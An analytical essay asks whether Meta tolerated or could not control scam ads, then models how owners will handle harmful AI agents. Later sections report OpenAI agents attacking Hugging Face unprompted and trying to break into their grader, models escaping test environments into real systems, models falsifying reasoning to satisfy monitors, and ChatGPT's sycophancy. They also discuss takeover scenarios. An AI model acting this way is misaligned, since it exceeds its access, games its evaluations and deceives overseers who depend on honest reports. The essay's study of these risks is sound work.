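Other evidence suggests that the improvement was real but smaller than 96%. According to police figures reported by KOCPC, losses from all telephone and online fraud were 71% lower in July 2026 than in August 2024, and reported cases were 43% lower. Many things besides Meta's ads affect those numbers. In the summer of 2025, Taipei's city government notified Meta of 1,763 infractions on Facebook in under four weeks, according to Taipei Times (2025).

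Some of the harm moved abroad, because many advertisers target several countries at once. If a fraudster spreads $1,000 equally over five countries and one of them starts to require verification, Meta's system spends $250 in each of the other four. Meta's staff found that both the revenue and the harm from ads blocked in Taiwan moved to the remaining countries. Complying in Taiwan therefore cost Meta little, and the drop there overstates the benefit to the world.

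Requiring verification worldwide would leave fraudsters no country where they could avoid it, but they would also try harder to pass the check. In Taiwan, a fraudster without papers could just stop targeting the country's 23 million people. Worldwide verification might therefore work better or worse than it did there.

### Japan's searches

Meta responded to pressure differently in Japan. In 2024 it feared that Japanese regulators would also require it to verify advertisers. It knew that they judged its progress by searching the Ad Library, a public database of its ads. Staff found the keywords and celebrity names that people searched for most, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up. Eventually they found none for days at a time. A Japanese legislator praised the decline, and Japan did not require verification.

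Stone says there is nothing misleading about this, because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Meta did remove the ads it found from both. But if, for example, the regulators' searches could reach 5% of the scam ads, deleting those would remove 5% of the harm and all of the evidence the regulators were using. Meta would have lowered $v$, the cost of the harm to Meta, while leaving most of the harm in place. It later added the tactic to a global "playbook" for delaying verification rules.

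The checks for an incentive change would have misled an observer in Japan, because the number of scam ads visible to observers fell quickly after the pressure rose. To avoid this, regulators need to measure the ads users actually see, for example by sampling volunteers' feeds.

### Google and TikTok

Google began phasing in verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Meta therefore can't claim that verification is impossible for a large advertising company. It also can't easily blame competition, because Google, its biggest rival, had already accepted the cost, and Meta lobbied against rules that would have applied to its competitors too.

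Meta's own staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their trade and concluded in April 2025 that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google. Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese business, reported that TikTok was stricter than Meta and that Google required thorough identity checks.

Nobody can say how much less fraud Google carries, though. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* notes that no platform publishes the share of its ads that are scams. Google removed 415 million scam ads in 2024, and Meta had removed 134 million in 2025 by early November. These counts don't show which company carries less fraud, since a company may remove more ads because it looks harder or because it attracts more fraud. Google's ads also often answer a search, whereas Meta's appear unasked in a feed, so verification may not have the same effect on both.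 The comparison shows that verification is feasible, but not how much fraud it prevents.

### What Meta could not easily stop

Meta faces professional criminals. Gangs in Southeast Asia run scam compounds staffed by forced labor, and Meta's documents cite an estimate that the compounds cost consumers $63 billion a year. Propellerfish found people trading fake and stolen accounts, as well as documents forged with AI to pass Meta's checks. A gang can also pay somebody with genuine papers to apply. Beijing Tengze, a registered company, was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, and Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules on deception. Reuters found that the address of its registered headquarters didn't exist. An identity check would stop amateurs more reliably than it would stop a company like Beijing Tengze.

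The Chinese agencies are a weaker excuse. Meta sells most of its Chinese ads through 11 large agencies. These share accounts with smaller agencies, which serve advertisers that Meta never meets. Propellerfish judged the system impossible to police closely. But Meta designed the system, pays the agencies a commission of about 10% and gives their ads special protection. When Meta's software flags an agency's ad, the ad keeps running until a person reviews it, which can take days or never happen.

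Jeff Horwitz, one of the two reporters, tested that protection in November 2025. Through agencies recruited online, he placed ads offering a 10% weekly return, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. Over 20,000 people saw them. When he had tried without an agency, Meta's systems shut down his ads at once. Meta's software could therefore recognize such ads, but the company's rules kept it from acting. He could not target Taiwan or Singapore, because both require verification.

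Rob Leathern, who used to run business integrity at Facebook, told Lazarus that Meta could measure violations by agency and "just fire your worst-performing customers." This would need no new technology, although the worst advertisers would probably move to other agencies.

The risk to honest advertisers is a better excuse. In the autumn of 2024 Singapore's police sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke its written rules. The rest included offers of designer goods at 80% off. Meta could have written stricter rules, but some shops do clear their stock at that discount, and no software can reliably distinguish them from scams before customers complain. Small businesses would suffer most from wrongful bans. Verification spares them most of that harm, but a fraudster who passes it can still run the same offer.

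### What changed in 2026

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 55% in 2024 and 70% at the time of the announcement. The remaining 10% is to come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop. This is close to the universal verification that Meta had refused a year earlier. The announcement came three months after the Reuters stories and amid calls in the US Senate for an investigation, which suggests that pressure played a part. But Meta had been extending verification country by country before the stories, so they may only have sped it up.

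Progress is hard to judge from outside. Haberler's *Meta reklamverenlerin yüzde 90'ını doğrulamayı hedefliyor* (2026) reports that in November Sezen Yeşil, Meta's public policy director for Turkey and Azerbaijan, said Meta had verified 50% of its advertisers. Those advertisers could account for a far larger share of revenue, because big advertisers spend more.

Meta has also acted against the gangs directly. Digital Journal's *Meta acts against 3.7 mn scammers' accounts with Singapore police help* (2026) reports that it acted against 3.7 million scammers' accounts with help from Singapore's police. Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026) describes an October operation against West African networks, in which it joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries. The scale of this enforcement reflects Meta's effort, but also how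 quickly fraudsters replace what they lose.

On December 3 the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam ads had been shown billions of times in the European Union, and that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind its ads, for instance by verifying advertisers. If it confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion on 2025 revenue, or twelve times the penalties Meta's staff had expected. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and pointed to the 159 million scam ads it had taken down in a year. The European consumer group BEUC welcomed the findings but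 said that other large platforms have the same problem.

American courts have so far established little about what Meta could have done about scam ads. Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now* reports that in July a federal judge dismissed two suits over ads for stock frauds that had cost investors nearly $30 million, because federal securities law barred the claims. The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), filed in May, accuses Meta of choosing profit over proven ways to prevent scams. It relies on public documents, many of them Reuters stories, so it doesn't independently confirm Reuters's reporting. But if the case proceeds, the county's lawyers could obtain the tests that Reuters didn't see in full.

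### Dividing the harm

A rough division of the $16.6 billion that Meta's 10.1% estimate implies for 2024 looks like this:

| Part of the revenue from violating ads | Rough size | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| China's excess over the rate in other countries | $1.8 billion (11%) | Tolerated |
| Other ads that verifying every advertiser would stop | up to $4.3 billion (26%) | Tolerated, if Meta's tests hold worldwide |
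| The rest | $10.5 billion or more (63%) | Partly untested, partly uncontrollable |

The $1.8 billion corresponds to the ten percentage points that Meta's team removed in China in 2024. The $4.3 billion comes from applying the 29% from Meta's tests to everything else. It is less reliable because 29% was the best test result and covered only scam ads, while the total also includes banned goods.

On this evidence, Meta tolerated up to about 37% of the harm, less than the 50% level set at the start. The last row of the table probably contains more tolerated harm. Meta could have stopped protecting its agencies' ads, banned big spenders after eight strikes or lowered the 95% threshold, all without inventing anything new. Nobody outside the company knows how much harm these steps would have prevented.

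Stone's defense is the best evidence that Meta could have halved the harm. He says user reports of scam ads fell by 58% worldwide in the 18 months before November 2025. If reports track the number of scams, Meta did halve the harm once it tried, which implies it could have done so earlier. But reports may also have fallen because users stopped filing them. Staff estimated in 2023 that Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid reports about scam messages, and people who get no answer tend to give up.

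The classification is therefore mixed. Meta almost certainly tolerated a harm worth billions of dollars a year, since the Chinese figures alone establish more than $1 billion. It likely tolerated at least a third of the total harm, and plausibly more than half. Some remainder would survive every measure anyone has tried, because criminals adapt and some scams look like honest sales, but we can only guess its size.

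Meeting the 90% verification target would test how much of the harm Meta could control. If Meta publishes the violating share of its revenue before and after meeting the target, and the share falls from around 10% to 3%, most of the harm was tolerated. If the share stays above 7% with nearly every risky advertiser verified, fraudsters have learned to pass the check, and more of the harm was beyond Meta's control than the table suggests. The tests that Meta shelved in 2024 would also help, as would comparable figures from Google, which has verified nearly all its advertisers for years. If Google's share were close to Meta's, the case against Meta would be much weaker.

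## Turn classified cases into a forecast about AI agents

The mixed verdict on Meta's scam ads isn't enough to predict how owners will handle AI agents. Many such verdicts can help if the forecaster separately estimates how often an owner will have a method that stops a misbehaving agent and how often an owner with such a method will pay to use it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, covers both in one sentence of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back at signs of trouble, by choice or because somebody makes them.

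### Whether owners can, and whether they will pay

The chance that a harm continues has two parts:

$$P(\text{continues}) = P(\text{unable}) + P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{won't pay} \mid \text{able}).$$

Suppose owners can stop 70% of the harms their agents cause, and they pay to stop half of those. Then 30% of the harms continue because owners can't stop them and another 35% because owners won't pay to, for a total of 65%.

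Failed attempts to fix a harm are evidence about the ability to control it. Tolerated cases are mainly evidence about willingness to accept the downsides of a fix, but they also count in the estimate of ability because, by definition, a workable fix existed. Untested cases aren't evidence about either.

The platform record is weaker evidence about whether owners can control AI agents than about whether they will choose to. A ranking system doesn't react when engineers change its weights, whereas an agent acts on its own and may behave differently when it detects a test. The motives that kept platform owners from fixing harms, such as revenue and fear of rivals, are much the same for owners of agents.

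### Forty lasting harms

Suppose researchers list 40 platform harms that each lasted at least two years, and classify 12 as tolerated, 8 as uncontrollable and 20 as untested. (These numbers are invented.) The estimated share of harms that were beyond the owners' control depends heavily on how the researchers treat the untested ones.

| Reading of the list | Calculation | Share beyond control |
|---|---|---|
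| Every harm that lasted was beyond control | 40/40 | 100% |
| Owners could have stopped every untested harm | 8/40 | 20% |
| Owners could have stopped no untested harm | 28/40 | 70% |
| Only tested harms count | 8/20 | 40% |

The first reading is wrong because a harm can persist even when the owner is able to stop it, and 12 of the harms had a workable fix. Critics who favor the second reading habitually assume that an owner who never tried to fix a harm would have succeeded.

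The 40% is the best single estimate if the untested harms resemble the tested ones, but they may not. Some may have gone untested because nobody complained, even though a fix would have been easy. Others may have been left alone because engineers told their managers the problem was hopeless, in conversations that left no record.

Researchers who don't want to guess can still say that the share lies between 20% and 70%. The range is this wide because half the list, 20 cases, is untested. Settling 10 of them, for instance by watching what happens after a new fine, would shrink the range from 50 percentage points to 25, however those cases turned out.

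### Correcting for wrong labels

Coders, the people who sort the cases, will also get some wrong. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and they can correct for it with Rogan and Gladen's 1978 formula.

Let $u$ be the true share of tested harms that were uncontrollable and $r$ the share that coders label uncontrollable. Let $s$ be the share of truly uncontrollable harms that they label correctly, and $m$ the share of tolerated harms that they mislabel as uncontrollable. The derivation in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* starts from the fact that the "uncontrollable" pile contains correct labels and mistakes:

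$$r = s\,u + m\,(1-u), \quad\text{so}\quad u = \frac{r - m}{s - m}.$$

If coders catch 90% of true inability and mislabel 20% of tolerated cases, the 40% becomes

$$u = \frac{0.40 - 0.20}{0.90 - 0.20} \approx 29\%.$$

About 5.7 of the 20 tested harms were actually uncontrollable. The coders identified 5.1 of them and misclassified 2.9 of the 14.3 tolerated harms as uncontrollable, for a total of 8. The limits for the whole list of harms also fall, from 20% and 70% to about 14% and 64%.

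The correction can also raise the estimate. Coders may miss cases of true inability, as the earlier mortgage researchers missed lost jobs and illness. If the coders recognize only half of those cases and mislabel only 5% of tolerated ones, the same 40% becomes 78%.

Researchers can estimate those rates by giving coders old cases whose answers came out later, with the outcomes hidden. Facebook's weight on angry reactions would be a good test case, since setting it to zero turned out not to reduce users' activity. But most cases with known outcomes reached a court or a newspaper, and coders probably do better on them because they have more documents to read. A similar problem arises in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which is about estimating how much harmful content a platform carries. The correction for labeling errors is wrong if those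 errors are concentrated in certain kinds of content, such as posts that many people see.

False alarms matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If only 5 of 100 tested harms were uncontrollable, the coders with a 20% false-alarm rate would find 4.5 of them and add 19 tolerated ones, for a raw count of 23.5, nearly five times the true number. If platforms are rarely unable to control harms, $m$ therefore matters more than $s$.

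Coders who barely beat chance make the correction too unstable to use. Suppose they catch 60% of true inability and mislabel 40% of tolerated cases as inability. Relabeling a single harm then raises $r$ from 40% to 45% and the corrected share from zero to 25%. With the better coders, the same change moves the corrected share by only 7 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), on using AI models to grade answers, gives the general rule that the correction becomes unstable as the gap between $s$ and $m$ shrinks.

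Twenty cases is also a very small sample. Even if the researchers knew both error rates exactly, the 95% interval around the 29% would run from roughly zero to 60%. A real forecast from the platform record would probably be no more precise, and a single figure is hard to judge without knowing how many cases it rests on.

### Harms that never reach the list

A list of lasting harms omits every harm that an owner fixed quickly. This matters most for estimating owners' willingness to stop harms, because every controllable harm on the list is one that the owner declined to stop. An estimate based on the list alone would therefore put that willingness at zero.

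Suppose owners also fixed 30 harms within weeks, and nobody outside noticed. Then there are 50 harms for which we know whether the owner could stop them, and 8 of those (16%) were uncontrollable. Owners stopped 30 of the 42 they could stop, or 71%. The quickly fixed harms were probably easier and cheaper to fix, so these figures suit a forecast about everything that goes wrong with agents, while a forecast about the problems that make the news should use the figures for lasting harms.

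Leaks bias the list in the other direction, toward tolerated harms. An engineer who saw an executive reject a working fix has a reason to copy the memo, while a team whose fix never worked has little to expose. If documents surface for 75% of tolerated harms but only 40% of uncontrollable ones, the 12 tolerated and 8 uncontrollable harms on the list would imply true totals of 16 and 20. The 16 missing cases would be among the 20 that look untested. Inability would then account for 20 of 36 harms, or 56%, before any correction for coders' mistakes.

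Requiring that a harm lasted also excludes fast disasters such as Knight Capital's 45 minutes of runaway trading, the clearest loss of control described so far. Agents can do damage as quickly as Knight's router did, so a list meant for forecasting should include short failures.

Outsiders who can see a company's daily work could reduce these distortions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed that each leading AI company give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators. They could see failed attempts and problems the company fixed quietly, which usually don't leak. This would help forecasters only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they see.

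### How each mistake distorts policy

In the earlier example of invented agents, owners can stop 70% of harms and pay to stop half of those, so 65% continue. If a government introduced a fine large enough that owners would pay to stop 90% of the harms they can stop, the share that continues would fall to 37%.

An official who assumes every continuing harm is uncontrollable will expect the fine to change nothing and drop it, even though it would have ended 28 of every 100 harms. The official will probably spend the whole budget on technical research.

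An official who reads every continuing harm as a choice thinks that owners could stop all the harms but pay to stop only 35% of them. The official promises that a fine will leave 10% of the harms. When 37% remain, the natural response is to raise the fine, but no fine can get below 30% unless it also leads owners to invent new ways to stop harms, just as the Clean Air Act led carmakers to invent new technology. The same official may also let companies release agents early, expecting penalties to make them fix whatever goes wrong.

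Research that raised ability from 70% to 90% would leave 55% of the harms if owners stayed as reluctant as before. Combined with the fine, it would leave 19%.

The case for rules is easiest to make if companies tolerate harms they could prevent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that emerging technologies bend "toward money", that regulation rewards some uses and punishes others, and that the AI industry should not police itself. He is persuasive about companies' willingness to control their systems, but he gives no reason to think that a company under regulatory pressure will have a method that works. Fortune (2026) quotes a researcher who thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and also that nobody has a reliable way to align these systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."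 If he is right, a government would need both rules and research, and the rules would have to restrain what companies build until research produces a reliable method.

### Time to adapt, or a race

How much it matters that owners and governments are unable or unwilling to act today depends partly on how long they have to change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and his coauthors want to reform institutions rather than protect them as they are or assume that superintelligence will make them irrelevant. They favor several defenses, including aligning models, and call society's resilience to harm the most neglected.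 The paper builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet.

On this view, a record full of tolerated harms is fairly encouraging. Fines, audits and liability make companies less willing to tolerate harms, and institutions will have time to introduce these measures.

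The view is least convincing about what happens inside AI companies before a product is released, because slow adoption by hospitals doesn't delay an agent in a laboratory. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, without being asked to. By Amodei's account, they also tried to break into the software that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over much of the internet, and he thinks progress has sped up since about that summer because AI is doing more of the work of building its successors. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but report that expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the research papers that leading agents produced in their tests. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much time there is.

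Another argument is that more time wouldn't help, because competition can stop any owner from using the control it has. Paul Christiano gave an early version in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expects machine learning to make people much better at reaching goals they can measure, such as profit or fewer reported crimes, than goals they can't. He expects people to notice the damage and patch it for a while, until the whole system becomes too complex for anyone to patch. In his account, states that "put on the brakes" fall behind economically and militarily.

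Christiano adds that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying, or like ordinary conflicts between managers and the people they are supposed to serve. Tolerated harms on platforms would then be examples of those early stages, even though the owner could have fixed each of them. But the same record also fits a world of ordinary greed that never gets worse. One test that could distinguish the two is whether a penalty of a given size keeps leading to the same amount of repair as the systems grow more complex. On Christiano's account, it should lead to less and less.

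Kulveit and colleagues suggest that unwillingness might turn into inability because companies that expect AI to take over a task have less reason to train people to do it, and begin cutting back before the AI is ready. An owner who declines to pay for human oversight for five years may find that nobody is left who could provide it. The two terms in the forecast would then depend on each other, since tolerating a harm in 2026 would help to cause an uncontrollable one in 2031.

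Some evidence supports the competition argument. *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (Axios, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models after the company refused on safety grounds to drop limits on their military use, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, while critics think its agreement leaves broad room for military use. For the public, Anthropic's refusal mostly changed which company supplied the models.

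But companies have also made sacrifices for control without a law to force them. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same month, Anthropic argued that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. About two weeks later OpenAI announced a broad release that kept Astra's strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI's measure was targeted and a real sacrifice, but a delay of weeks doesn't show what the company would do if caution required a year's delay.

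Amodei sorts the steps of his plan by who has to act. A company can admit evaluators on its own. Limiting the rate of progress requires rivals to act together, with government support because some forms of coordination between them are legally difficult. Slowing progress worldwide requires agreement with authoritarian governments. A company acting alone would lose most on the later steps. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also proposed industry-wide limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that he suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the common standard. By the earlier test of what a company lobbies for, these proposals are mild evidence of good faith. The companies' response when a legislature drafts a limit that binds them would be better evidence.

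Amodei also thinks competition can push companies to act more responsibly. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This probably works for practices that cost little compared with the value of a good engineer. He admits that the method works best for the leading company and that leading speeds up the whole field. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow.

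### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter its users shows how the classification works on a language model. The update had reached all users by Friday, April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The problem was clear by Sunday. That night staff changed the system prompt, and on Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

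OpenAI could therefore stop this behavior within days, though the measure it used also discarded the update's improvements. It could also have held the update back. OpenAI says that some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off" but that nobody explicitly flagged flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that three of them said the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. In both accounts, the company launched the update because users in its A/B test liked it. Employees told the *Times* that those users were also more likely to come back each day.

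OpenAI restored the previous version, from late March, as the default. By Altman's own account it was also too flattering, but it had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose. In August OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can say how many of these crises a less flattering model would have prevented.

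From May to August, then, OpenAI could have taken the blunt measure of returning to an older model, but it declined. It doesn't seem to have had a model that kept the gains without the flattery. The harm counts as tolerated if "stopped" includes stopping it by giving up those gains. Otherwise, the company had no way to stop it until it built GPT-5. Ignorance only partly excuses the company. It wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress, but its policy researcher Gretchen Krueger had raised the danger to vulnerable users in 2020, and she told the *Times* that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

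By October, competition had made it harder for OpenAI to be cautious. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. As evidence about willingness, the episode resembles the platform record. OpenAI acted within a weekend when the chatbot's flattery embarrassed it in public, but took months to deal with the part of the problem that few people could see.

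### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

The hardest current case concerns unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports for Axios on the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies. They describe internal models as difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

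These sources are anonymous, and a claim that a product is too powerful to sell can be good advertising. But both companies are spending heavily to sell such models, so staff who say the best ones should not be released are mostly speaking against their employers' interest. Incidents that the companies disclosed themselves also support the staff's view. Fortune (2026) reports that both companies announced during the summer that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring.

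According to Mills' sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide or falsify their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. This is more worrying than anything in the platform record. Facebook could measure misinformation, change a ranking weight and measure again, but a developer whose model behaves well only under observation can't trust the second measurement and so may not know whether a fix has worked.

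The classification depends on what "stopped" means. If it means keeping a dangerous model from the public, the owners still have control, because they can decline to release it. If it means making the model safe to use, they have apparently tried and not yet succeeded, so this may be a case of genuine inability. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the summer's incidents support this, since they happened during internal testing.

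Willingness is also in doubt. Employees told Mills they fear executives will choose profits over safety. OpenAI answered that it has adopted requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic answered that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security. Neither company said in its reply how large a loss it would accept.

If one of these models later does serious damage, its owner may be unable to stop it at the time. Under the rule applied earlier to Facebook's missing tool for comments, that inability would still count as tolerated from the autumn of 2026 if the owner had continued at full speed. The owner's staff had given a specific warning, and Amodei himself had written in September that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.
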